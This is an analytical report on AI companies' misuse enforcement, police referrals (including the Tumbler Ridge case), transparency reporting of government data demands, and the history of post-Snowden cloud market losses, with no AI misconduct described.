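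The child-safety figures are more specific, because US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, about eight times Anthropic's figure. The difference could reflect the number of users, how many images they upload or how thoroughly each company checks for abuse material. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images and doesn't require stored conversations.

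### Why appeals do not give the error rate

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. That equals 0.4% of all 11.4 million bans and 10.6% of the 398,000 appeals, but neither percentage is the share of bans that were wrong.

The 0.4% is based on the assumption that every wrongly banned user appealed and won. Many people would give up, open another account or switch to a competitor. If half of those wrongly banned had appealed, and reviewers had recognised every mistake and reversed no correct ban, there would have been 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7% of the total. If only one in 20 had appealed, there would have been 840,000, or about 7%. Anthropic publishes nothing that would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

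The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, who may differ from other banned users. An honest customer who depends on Claude for work may be more likely to appeal than someone running thousands of fake accounts. The figure would then overstate the share of all bans that were mistaken. Reviewers can also err by rejecting an honest user's appeal or accepting a criminal's.

Successful appeals against Anthropic's bans rose about 25-fold between the last two six-month periods, much faster than the bans themselves. The company's automated bans may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more generous, or the new bans may have been of a kind that is easier to contest. Appeals also provide no information about the misuse that monitoring missed.

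### Tumbler Ridge: the account OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, her half-brother, five students and a teacher. Eleven days later Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police. Its misuse-scanning systems had detected the account. According to the Associated Press (2026), the company had considered alerting the police at the time but contacted them only after the attack.

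OpenAI explained the decision to Canadian ministers in a letter of 26 February. According to IBTimes UK, the company wrote that staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold" for a referral. She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

The parents of a girl she critically wounded filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI in March. Seven victims' families sued in April, and 30 more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, filed complaints in September. According to Courthouse News, the plaintiffs claim that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk and suggested contacting the police, but that the company's leaders refused. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the September complaints also allege that the public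 relations team overruled the investigators. OpenAI calls this false. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that the investigators and the legal department reported to him and that public relations played no part.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", Newsday reported. One of the lawsuits seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to keep out anyone whose account it has closed for violent misuse. OpenAI says that it has strengthened its safeguards and that its policy is to notify the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

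The pressure has spread beyond Canada. In June Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous. The state's attorney general is also criminally investigating the company over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Bond also interviewed Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and wants a legal duty to report violent threats. He said governments had come nowhere near a meaningful system of regulation. US law still allows emergency reports but does not require them.

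### Anthropic's wider terms and two calls to the police

Anthropic's consumer privacy policy changed on 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas compared the old and new texts. Under the new one, Anthropic may give personal data to the police or other third parties if it has a "good-faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary. The permitted purposes include preventing serious harm to people or property, addressing fraud or "other illegal activity", and enforcing the company's own terms. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* presents this as a clarification and says the changes apply only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, so business accounts are not affected.

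The previous version did not require a court order either. It already allowed disclosure that Anthropic judged necessary to protect someone's health or safety, prevent fraud or enforce its legal rights. The new text adds harm to property and illegal activity in general. It is also broader than Anthropic's separate policy on government requests. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private* (2026) summarises that policy as requiring legal process except in emergencies involving imminent physical harm or death. OpenAI's documents differ from each other in much the same way.

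In one of two referrals that soon became public, a man told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Drawing on the *San Francisco Standard*, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. The police had not arrested him by 4 September.

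Anthropic described this as its safeguards working as intended, but a delay of more than three days is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The company was also judging a threat against its own chief executive, so it had a personal stake that it would not have in most cases. It had reason to be nervous, because days after the man's messages, security guards stopped someone in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

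According to The American Prospect, Anthropic alerted the police but declined to show them the messages, citing internal policy. This protected the user's conversation, at least until the police obtained a warrant, but made it harder for officers to judge whether the user was joking or planning something. The magazine also quotes Anthropic as saying it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". Such a process could keep information about a person long after the original chat is gone.

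The Florida case moved faster. Before dawn on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Early the next morning she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report described in *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026), automated monitoring flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed them because they were so severe, then notified law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and prosecutors charged her with a felony on 30 September. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a diary. The court set her arraignment for 2 November. Anthropic had not publicly confirmed the details when the arrest became national news in early October.

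Florida's statute covers threats sent in a way that another person may see. A defence lawyer could argue that someone writing to a chatbot is not addressing a person. The prosecution could reply that Anthropic's human reviewers may see the message. On that argument, the monitoring that exposed the threat would also help make it a crime.

### Should companies report more, or less?

The argument for more reporting to the police starts with the Tumbler Ridge ban, which closed one account but left the user free to continue planning, on ChatGPT or elsewhere, and left OpenAI not knowing where to look. The police can also find out whether someone owns a gun, has threatened a school before or is already under investigation, which a company usually cannot. A chat that looks ambiguous to the company's reviewers might therefore alarm a local officer.

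A company deciding whether to report a user has an incentive to stay silent, because reporting invites headlines about spying and silence usually has no consequences for the company. Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, alleges that such considerations influenced OpenAI's choice. The incentive exists even if he is wrong about that case. A legal duty to report, with a published threshold, would reduce it.

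The argument for reporting less is largely that few people who write apparent threats mean them. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 users a year type something that reads like a threat of violence and ten of them mean it. If reviewers refer nine of the ten and 1% of the others, the police receive about 1,009 reports, nine of them about people who mean it. A lower threshold might catch all ten but also 5% of the others, so the police would receive about 5,010 reports, roughly 4,000 more, to identify one more dangerous person. That could still be worthwhile if it prevented a massacre, provided the police had time to investigate every report properly and did not start ignoring them.

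A mistaken report to the police can do far more damage than a mistaken ban. It can bring armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or lead to a criminal charge over words the writer never expected anyone to read. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a tension between users' privacy and companies' responsibility to prevent violence. The two can conflict within a single case. Someone might tell a chatbot about violent thoughts and accept its advice to seek help, but say nothing if they expected a visit from the police.

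For users outside the United States, it also matters which police receive a report. Anthropic's phrase "other illegal activity" is not limited to violent crime or to American law, and in some countries it is illegal to insult the ruler or to be gay. None of the known referrals involves such laws, but a dissident can rely only on the company's discretion. A narrower clause covering only threats to life would have permitted both of Anthropic's reports.

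Much of the disagreement is over whether danger must be "imminent" before a company reports a user to the police. The Florida messages named a target, mentioned a new gun and came a day apart, so they would meet almost any threshold. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the attack, and a rule that requires imminent danger will usually miss someone that far from acting, even if the company applies it well. Without that requirement, companies will report many people who are angry, ill or writing fiction. Whether a moderate threshold would have caught the Tumbler Ridge case depends on what the June 2025 conversations contained, which the two sides describe very differently. The plaintiffs say investigators saw a credible threat against real people.

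A company could also report a threat without handing over the conversation, as Anthropic did in San Francisco, and let the police ask a judge for the text. That would add a check by someone outside the company but cause some delay, so it would suit a worrying pattern over several weeks better than a threat to attack someone that night.

None of these three cases shows that keeping everyone's conversations for longer would have prevented violence. Anthropic's systems caught the Florida messages within days. OpenAI had also detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and its staff had discussed her account, but it had no way to recognise her when she came back. To do that, it would have needed to keep identifying details of banned users rather than everyone's chats.

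It is impossible to tell how often Anthropic or OpenAI calls the police. Both companies publish figures on government demands, but neither Anthropic's Transparency Hub nor OpenAI's equivalent page gives a total for the threats they report on their own initiative. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts the Florida chat as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. Brinsa points out that Anthropic has published neither its threshold for a referral nor what happens to flagged conversations below it.

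## What do transparency reports show about government access?

Companies publish much more about the demands they receive from governments than about the users they report on their own initiative. A transparency report is a company's periodic count of government demands for user data and of its responses. OpenAI and Anthropic publish one for each half-year. They adopted the practice from older internet companies, which had to go to court after the Snowden disclosures before they could publish anything useful about national security orders.

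### How companies won the right to publish

Google published the first transparency report in April 2010, a map showing how many requests for user data each country's authorities had made in the second half of 2009. Twitter followed in 2012 and Microsoft in early 2013. In March 2013 the FBI let Google include the number of national security letters it received, but only in ranges of 1,000. Companies still could not publish anything about FISA orders.

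This became a serious problem for the companies in June 2013, when Google denied giving the NSA direct access to its servers but could not publish the figures that might have supported the denial. According to a timeline by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Google asked the government on 11 June for permission to release aggregate numbers and petitioned the secret FISA court a week later. Yahoo, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Facebook filed similar motions, and Apple filed its own brief.

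The government offered companies two choices that summer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014). A company could combine FISA orders with every other request it received, including those from local police, and report the total in bands of 1,000. Or it could publish exact figures for criminal cases and a band for national security letters, but nothing about FISA. Facebook chose the combined total and reported 9,000 to 10,000 requests for the second half of 2012. Readers could not tell how many came from intelligence agencies and how many from, for example, a sheriff looking for a missing child. Google already published its criminal requests separately, so it would have had to give less detail than before to include FISA orders.

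The five companies settled on 27 January 2014. The terms let them report exact numbers of criminal demands. They could report national security orders only in bands, either 1,000 wide for each of several categories or 250 wide for a single total. A company that used the wider bands had to hold back FISA figures for six months. It also had to wait two years before counting the first order for a new product if the government decided that the figure would reveal a new kind of surveillance. In the meantime, the company could say only that its report might or might not leave out such an order.

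*Gov't, Internet companies reach deal on disclosure* (Holland, 2014) reported that technology companies and privacy advocates praised the deal, though it did not allow companies to disclose everything they wanted. In the first reports under the new rules, every company's count for each kind of order fell in the lowest band, 0 to 999 in six months, which showed why companies wanted to disclose more. The counts of accounts were more informative. Yahoo reported that FISA orders for content had covered between 30,000 and 30,999 accounts in the first half of 2013.

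### The bands in current law

Congress wrote the bands into law in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 and added two narrower options. PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders* summarises the four formats. In each, a company reports how many orders it received and how many accounts or other identifiers they targeted.

| How often | What the company counts | Width of band | Delay | AI company using it |
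|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | National security letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders, each separately | 1,000 | About six months for FISA | |
| Twice a year | National security letters and FISA orders, separately | 500 | About six months for FISA | |
| Twice a year | All national security orders together | 250 | None | OpenAI |
| Once a year | All national security orders together | 100 | One year | Anthropic |

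Because of the six-month delay, the edition of AT&T's *Transparency Report* that covers other legal demands in the second half of 2025 gives FISA figures for the first half. The 2015 act also shortened the wait before reporting a new product's first order from two years to 540 days. That wait applies only to the formats with bands of 500 or 1,000, so it does not affect OpenAI's or Anthropic's figures.

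OpenAI reports national security orders sooner than Anthropic does, but in wider bands. Its lowest band covers up to 249 orders per half-year, or 498 a year, while Anthropic's covers up to 99 a year. Anthropic's delay matters for the dispute over its logs because the company began requiring 30 days of retention for its strongest models in June 2026 but cannot publish a national security figure for that year until the end of 2027. Customers who want to know whether the new logs led to secret orders will have to wait until then, and will probably learn only that the year's total was between 0 and 99.

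Twitter challenged these restrictions. It had not been a party to the 2014 settlement, and in April of that year it sent the government a draft report with more detail than the settlement allowed. According to Twitter's complaint, available from Docket Alarm, the government replied in September that the draft contained classified information and that Twitter could not release it. Twitter sued the following month, arguing that the First Amendment protected its right to publish the figures, including a zero for any kind of order it had not received.

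The case lasted more than nine years, and Twitter lost. A district judge ruled for the government in 2020, an appeals court agreed in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. The appeals judges accepted that the government was restricting speech because of its content, which American courts rarely permit. But they held that national security justified the restriction and that it went no further than necessary. They relied partly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see. If OpenAI or Anthropic sued for the right to publish exact numbers, they would therefore have little chance of winning, although the 2015 act allows the government to agree to a more detailed report.

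### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

Companies can give exact counts of ordinary police demands, even when a court has forbidden them to tell the user. The table combines the half-yearly reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, but leaves out OpenAI's figures for January to June 2025. "Content" means prompts, answers and files, and "non-content" means details such as names, email addresses and payment records. Figures in brackets are the number of requests for which the company handed over data.

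| Company and half-year | Non-content requests | Accounts | Content requests | Accounts | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 49 | 8 (6) | 11 | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 114 | 13 (10) | 17 | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 307 | 75 (62) | 84 | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | Not on summary page | 146 | Not on summary page | 28 |
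| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1 (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 55 | 2 (2) | 8 | 0 |

OpenAI counts only the accounts for which it disclosed data, while Anthropic lists accounts for all the requests it received, including the 13 non-content requests that produced no data. Anthropic received seven requests in late 2025 to preserve data from 29 accounts. By late November 2026, it had published its account bans for the first half of 2026 but listed no government-request report for those months.

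These numbers are small for the technology industry. American police and prosecutors alone sent Microsoft 5,587 demands for data about its consumer users in late 2025, about 18 times OpenAI's total of 309. Microsoft's figure covers all its consumer services, so it does not show how often the police wanted conversations with its Copilot chatbot.

Both companies turned down, or could not fulfil, a substantial share of requests. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to about two-thirds of non-content requests and more than four-fifths of content requests. A judge has normally already approved requests for content, which may explain the higher rate. OpenAI disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests, which do not require a court order. The report does not explain the other nine. OpenAI may have judged that they were not real emergencies or had no matching account.

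The counts also reveal requests hidden in sealed court files. In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) described the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data, which a court in Maine had just unsealed. But OpenAI had already reported 21 content requests for 2024, which are search warrants and similar orders. Some may have come from state or foreign authorities. Even so, the company's reports had shown that authorities were asking for users' chats some time before the public could read a federal example.

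### Are requests growing faster than users?

Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose about elevenfold, from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026. The number of requests per user is a better guide than the total to the chance that police will ask for a particular user's data.

In the first of those years, requests and users grew at about the same rate. Requests increased 4.4 times between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled in the year to August 2025, according to figures from the head of ChatGPT in *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The number of accounts for which OpenAI disclosed data grew more slowly than users. If no account appears in more than one category, the total rose about threefold, from 132 to 392.

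Requests then grew faster than the number of users, rising 2.6-fold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. OpenAI's weekly users increased by only about half over a longer period, from just over 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. Investigators may have learned from cases like the one in Maine that chats make good evidence, or people may have begun to confide more in ChatGPT. Some of the increase may also reflect earlier growth in users, because an investigation can begin months after a crime. Two half-years of data are not enough to separate these explanations.

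The risk per user is still low. OpenAI received fewer than one request per million weekly users in the first half of 2026, by either of the two user figures. In late 2025, it disclosed the content of 84 accounts, about one for every ten million weekly users. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) gives the number of accounts with disclosed data as "more than 80", but this covers only accounts whose content OpenAI disclosed. The total is nearly five times as high if it includes accounts for which OpenAI disclosed names, payment details and similar records.

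The risk also varies widely around the average. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes has almost no chance of facing a warrant, while a political activist or a suspect's business partner may face a much higher risk. Google's map listed requests by country in 2010, but neither company's table does, so the woman in Lyon cannot find out whether French police have ever asked OpenAI for anyone's chats.

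A single government request can also expose more than it would have a few years ago. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a meeting of the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. At the meeting, Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, pointed out that AI agents may have access to a user's email, workplace messages, browsing history and passwords. What a government can obtain depends on how much of this data the provider stores and whether the provider can link it to a person.

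In the Maine case, an undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of a child exploitation site, who mentioned some prompts he had typed into ChatGPT. The government asked OpenAI to identify the person behind them. Abdalla calls this a "reverse search" and considers this one appropriate, but warns that the authorities could misuse the technique without safeguards. To find a prompt's author, a provider may have to search the stored prompts of millions of people, but if it finds one match, its transparency report shows only one request and one account.

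### The difference between zero and 249

OpenAI reported receiving 0–249 national security orders, affecting 0–249 accounts, for July to December 2025. Anthropic reported 0–99 orders for each of 2023 and 2024. In OpenAI's format, a company that received no orders for five years would publish the same reports as one that received 249 every six months, or 2,490 in total.

The restriction applies only to companies under a gag order, so a company without one can publish a plain zero. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, reports "None" for every half-year from 2020 to June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic report bands instead, but this does not prove that they have received orders. A company might use a band before it receives any, because a later change from "none" to "0–249" would reveal the first one. Anthropic's use of a band for 2023, the year it launched Claude, is consistent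 with either explanation. OpenAI's report for late 2024 had no national security section and its report for late 2025 did, which might indicate a first order or only a change of policy.

The bands do rule out large-scale collection. If OpenAI's figure is accurate, national security orders affected fewer than 250 of its accounts in the second half of 2025, compared with at least 30,000 at Yahoo in the first half of 2013. This is useful evidence against the belief that American agencies routinely obtain ChatGPT users' conversations from OpenAI, but it is much less useful to a diplomat or defence supplier, who might reasonably expect their account to be among those affected.

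Readers can't fill the gap with the government's own statistics either. GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish yearly totals of FISA orders and estimates of their targets, but it doesn't require a breakdown by company. The public therefore knows that section 702 has hundreds of thousands of targets but not which providers supply their data.

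### Data that reaches governments without a request

Even exact figures would cover only part of what governments learn about AI users. Intelligence agencies can break into a network or copy data from cables, as the NSA did to Google and Yahoo. The provider may not know about this and so can't count it. Police can also read conversations on a suspect's phone. TechSpot describes a *Washington Post* review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, and notes that in many cases the police do not need records from the AI company.

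Companies send far more reports to the authorities than they receive demands from them. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent about 160 reports of suspected child abuse material or child endangerment for every government request it received. According to OpenAI's child-safety report, these reports may include details about the user and the material itself, and the clearing house that receives them passes them to the police. Several reports can concern the same person, so there are probably fewer suspects than reports. Readers who look only at the government requests, which OpenAI publishes on the same page as the report total, would miss this much larger flow of data.

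The half-yearly counts of government requests do not include voluntary referrals of violent threats. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI separately disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, more than the 146 demands for content it received in the previous six months. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. At least one referral crossed a border, when OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer's chats and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including a count of referrals.

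Anthropic has a further reporting obligation, for which its transparency reports have no category. In June 2026 the US government ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models. According to DW, the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to "report any malicious activity to the US government". The agreement's published terms do not specify whether such reports would describe an attack without naming anyone or include account details and prompts.

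Demands to business customers are missing from transparency reports for a different reason. Anthropic refers agencies to the customer first, so an employer may receive the order for an employee's conversations with Claude and supply the data itself, which leaves Anthropic with no request to report. This may help explain why Anthropic received only 22 requests in late 2025. A company with mainly business customers can therefore publish very low numbers even if those customers' data is no harder for governments to obtain.

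The counts also exclude requests from private litigants. OpenAI (2026) handles civil subpoenas under a separate process. The 20 million conversations in the *New York Times* case do not appear as government requests, although a judge ordered their disclosure. Someone worried about strangers reading their chats might care more about that order than about the 84 accounts in OpenAI's report.

### Do the reports restore trust?

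Google and the other companies that went to court in 2013 evidently expected to benefit from publishing, or at least to suffer less harm from secrecy. OpenAI also links publishing to trust, introducing its counts of government requests with the words "Your trust is important to us". But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes evidence that the counts have changed what users believe or do.

There are reasons to expect transparency reports to have some effect. An upper limit of 249 accounts could correct exaggerated beliefs about government access to ChatGPT, like those many people held about PRISM. Outsiders can also use the counts to notice a change. If OpenAI reported 10,000 content requests in one half-year, customers and journalists would demand an explanation, and the company knows this when it decides how firmly to resist government requests.

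Transparency reports offer less reassurance to the users most worried about intelligence agencies, because companies publish exact figures for police requests but only ranges starting at zero for intelligence orders. These users must also trust the company to count correctly, and those who already suspect it of secretly helping the government may not. The incomplete denials of 2013 give them some grounds for doubt.

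Publishing request counts could even reduce trust in a company, by drawing bad press that a company publishing nothing would avoid. Requests usually increase as a service grows, and the larger number can look alarming if the number of users isn't given. TechSpot cited OpenAI's figures for late 2025 as evidence of a "sharp increase" in requests, in an article warning readers that their chats had little legal protection. The warning was fair, but requests per user had barely changed over the year the article described.

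OpenAI and Anthropic could make their reports more useful without any change in the law. They could list requests by country alongside the number of users, separate reverse searches from requests about a known person, and count voluntary referrals in the same table. A researcher could then test the effect by showing the report to a random half of a group of customers and comparing what the two halves later bought or typed. Asking people only whether they like transparency would give much weaker evidence, because they can approve of a report and still move their data elsewhere.

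## Did cloud customers leave American providers after 2013?

The Snowden disclosures of 2013 gave companies abroad a strong reason to stop storing data with American providers. Their response is some of the best evidence on whether fear of government access drives customers away. American firms then led the market for cloud computing, in which customers rent storage, processing power and software over the internet. Analysts soon forecast that these firms would lose tens of billions of dollars. Some customers did leave, particularly governments. But the largest American providers kept growing, and between 2017 and 2022 European providers lost almost half their share of the European market.

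### How ITIF arrived at $35 billion

The best-known forecast came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, estimated that American cloud providers would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over the three years to 2016. He started from forecasts of the cloud market outside the United States and American firms' share of it. He then assumed that this share would be 10 percentage points lower by 2016 in one scenario and 20 points lower in the other, and counted the difference as lost revenue.

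| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud market outside the US | $75.9 billion | $84.8 billion | $113.9 billion |
| American share without PRISM | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| American share, smaller loss | 80% | 73% | 65% |
| American share, larger loss | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Revenue lost, smaller loss | $3.8 billion | $6.4 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Revenue lost, larger loss | $3.8 billion | $8.5 billion | $22.8 billion |

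Castro expected American firms' share of the foreign market to fall from 85% to 75% even without PRISM, so a falling share would not have confirmed the forecast. The market was growing so fast that even the worse scenario had their foreign revenue rising slightly, from $60.7 billion in 2014 to $62.6 billion in 2016, so rising American sales after 2013 don't refute the forecast either.

The figures of 10 and 20 points came from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that promotes good security practice. It polled 456 of its members between 25 June and 9 July 2013, while the leaks dominated the news, according to Associations Now's *How the NSA Scandal Is Hurting Cloud Computing* (2013). Of the 207 members outside the United States who answered, 10% said they had cancelled a project with an American provider, 56% said their company would be less likely to use one, and 31%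 reported no effect on their plans, according to SC Media's *Overseas companies reluctant to use U.S. cloud after Snowden NSA leaks*.

Ten per cent of the 207 respondents is about 21 people. A count of people who cancelled a project doesn't show how much the projects were worth, or whether the work went to a foreign rival or back to the customer's own servers. Castro admitted that the data were "still thin", and he gave no calculation linking these answers to the 20 points in his worse scenario. The alliance warned that its members worried more than most about trust in the cloud. But it surveyed them within five weeks of the first leaks, when many companies were still tied to existing contracts, so more cancellations could have followed.

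### Forrester's $180 billion and its later reassessment

Later in August 2013 the research firm Forrester argued that ITIF's estimate was too low. Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* put the possible loss at $180 billion by 2016. Forrester accepted the $35 billion and added $10 billion for American companies that might choose foreign providers for their overseas business. It then assumed that customers would become equally wary of other governments' spying. That would cost cloud providers outside the United States a further $35 billion, and the wider hosting and outsourcing industry there about $100 billion. (The wording leaves it unclear whether the $100 billion includes the $35 billion, but the total reaches $180 billion only if it does not.)

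Three-quarters of the $180 billion was therefore a loss to firms outside the United States. Later accounts overlooked this. *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers Not as Bad* (Henderson, 2015), for example, described the whole sum as a prediction about American cloud providers. Forrester itself called the scenario "probably unrealistic". It expected most companies to stay because the benefits of the cloud outweighed the risk, and advised them to encrypt their data with keys they held themselves.

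Forrester checked the forecast by surveying more than 3,000 businesses in June and July 2014. Henderson reported that 26% of those in Canada, Europe, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region had stopped or reduced their spending on internet-based services from American firms. Of these, 34% gave fear of American surveillance as a reason. Others wanted to support domestic companies or had to obey rules against storing data abroad. So about 9% of the foreign businesses had cut spending because they feared surveillance.

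Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* put the loss to American cloud and outsourcing companies at $47 billion over three years and called the earlier fears "overblown". Almost all of that loss was in outsourcing, in which a customer pays another company to run its computer systems. Henderson quoted a Forrester analyst who put the loss on cloud services and platforms at just over $500 million between 2014 and 2016. That is about 0.2% of the foreign revenue that Castro had expected American cloud firms to earn in those years, and less than a fortieth of his lower estimate of the loss. Forrester and Castro may have defined "cloud" differently, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

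The share of customers who reacted was 9%, close to the 10% the Cloud Security Alliance had found. The forecast was wrong mainly in how it converted that share into lost revenue. A company that moves one sensitive database out of an American data centre counts as a customer who cut spending, but it may leave the rest of its business where it was.

ITIF instead raised its estimate. Two months after Forrester's reassessment, Castro and McQuinn (2015) wrote in *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* that the cost would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, but they gave no new total. They broadened the claim from cloud computing to the whole American technology industry and supported it with a list of companies that had lost business. Such a list can show that losses happened, but it leaves out the customers who stayed. ITIF was also using the losses to argue for surveillance reform and against foreign protectionism,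 so it had a reason to look for large ones.

### Fear before and after the leaks

Most other surveys measured opinions and plans. In 2014, the Japanese telecoms company NTT Communications, which sells cloud services, commissioned a poll of 1,000 IT decision-makers in Britain, France, Germany, Hong Kong and the United States. According to Out-Law's *Survey reveals impact of Snowden leaks on business attitudes to cloud computing*, one in six businesses was delaying or cancelling cloud contracts because of the leaks, and 31% had decided to move data "to where they know it will be safe". The two groups may overlap.

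Neither answer specifies that the business was leaving an American provider. American respondents were the most anxious, with 86% saying they would re-examine every cloud and hosting arrangement if they had the time and money, compared with 65% of Germans and 62% of the British. The poll seems to reflect general unease about the cloud as well as distrust of the United States. Castro and McQuinn cite a more specific result from a 2014 survey of British and Canadian businesses, a quarter of which planned to pull company data out of the United States, though such a move is expensive and easier to announce than to carry out.

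One pair of surveys found less fear after the disclosures than before. Lieberman Software, an American security company, asked IT professionals in November 2012 what discouraged them from using the cloud, and 48% mentioned the government. When it repeated the survey with nearly 280 security professionals at the RSA Conference in San Francisco in early 2014, the figure was 33%, according to Digitalisation World's *Government surveillance is driving a third of organizations away from the Cloud*. The share who preferred to keep sensitive data on their own networks also fell, from 86% to 80%.

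The drop is too large to be due to chance if the first sample was about as big as the second, but the question may have changed. In 2014, Lieberman described both figures as fear of "government snooping". But when the first result came out, Help Net Security's *Fear of government snooping hinders cloud adoption* reported that the 48% were put off by "government and legal interference", and SecurityWeek's *Lieberman* wrote of "government or legal action". Someone worried about lawsuits or regulators could have said yes in 2012 and no in 2014. People who attend a security conference in California may also differ from those Lieberman asked the first time.

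The fall in fear could still be partly real. Infosecurity Magazine's *Survey Suggests Trust in the Cloud is Slowly Increasing*, which gives the later figure as 30%, suggests that the leaks replaced a vague fear with a more definite one. Security professionals already knew that American law let the government obtain cloud data, and some may have believed official assurances that the NSA did not steal commercial secrets. Suspicion was common before June 2013. SC Media reported that the encryption company Voltage surveyed senior IT and security staff at a London trade show that spring and found that 62% already believed the government looked at their cloud data without telling them. Fewer customers will leave over a disclosure that confirms their suspicions than over one that surprises them.

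### Who actually left

The clearest departures involved governments. In June 2014 Germany's interior ministry announced that it would not continue a contract with the American company Verizon to provide internet service to several government departments. Capacity Media (2014) reported that the ministry's spokesman cited signs that Verizon was "legally required to provide certain things to the NSA". Brazil dropped plans to use Microsoft Outlook for government email, and India's Election Commission abandoned a project with Google to help voters find information. Governments have more to fear from foreign intelligence than most businesses do because their officials are obvious targets, and they also had to satisfy voters.

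Cisco's losses are harder to interpret. The company, which makes the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, reported a 10% fall in Chinese sales in 2013, and its chief executive, John Chambers, said the NSA revelations were a factor. Reports that the NSA had tampered with Cisco equipment gave Chinese buyers a good reason for caution. But Capacity Media pointed out that China may also have been retaliating for American restrictions on its own manufacturers, Huawei and ZTE. Castro and McQuinn report that China's approved list for smaller government purchases included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none in 2014. China could have removed them to favour its own industry, even if it had no fear of spying.

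Some small hosting companies lost a much larger share of their business than the giants did. ServInt, a web host in Virginia, told reporters that foreign customers had fallen from 60% of its business to nearly 30%. If its American business stayed the same size, its foreign business shrank by about 70%. A website is usually easier to move than a large company's software, and the customers of a small host may have found close substitutes at home. Some of those substitutes were growing fast. Castro noted that Artmotion, a Swiss host, reported a 45% rise in revenue in the month after the PRISM story, and Runbox, a Norwegian email service, gained 34% more customers in a year. Both companies were far too small to affect Amazon's or Microsoft's results.

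Larger cloud companies lost particular contracts but kept growing. A German insurer withdrew a customer database that it had planned to entrust to Salesforce, an American seller of online business software. Castro and McQuinn also cite Salesforce's $124 million deficit in the quarter after the revelations as evidence of damage. But a deficit can come from spending as well as from lost sales, and Capacity Media reported that Salesforce's revenue had grown 36% in its latest quarter.

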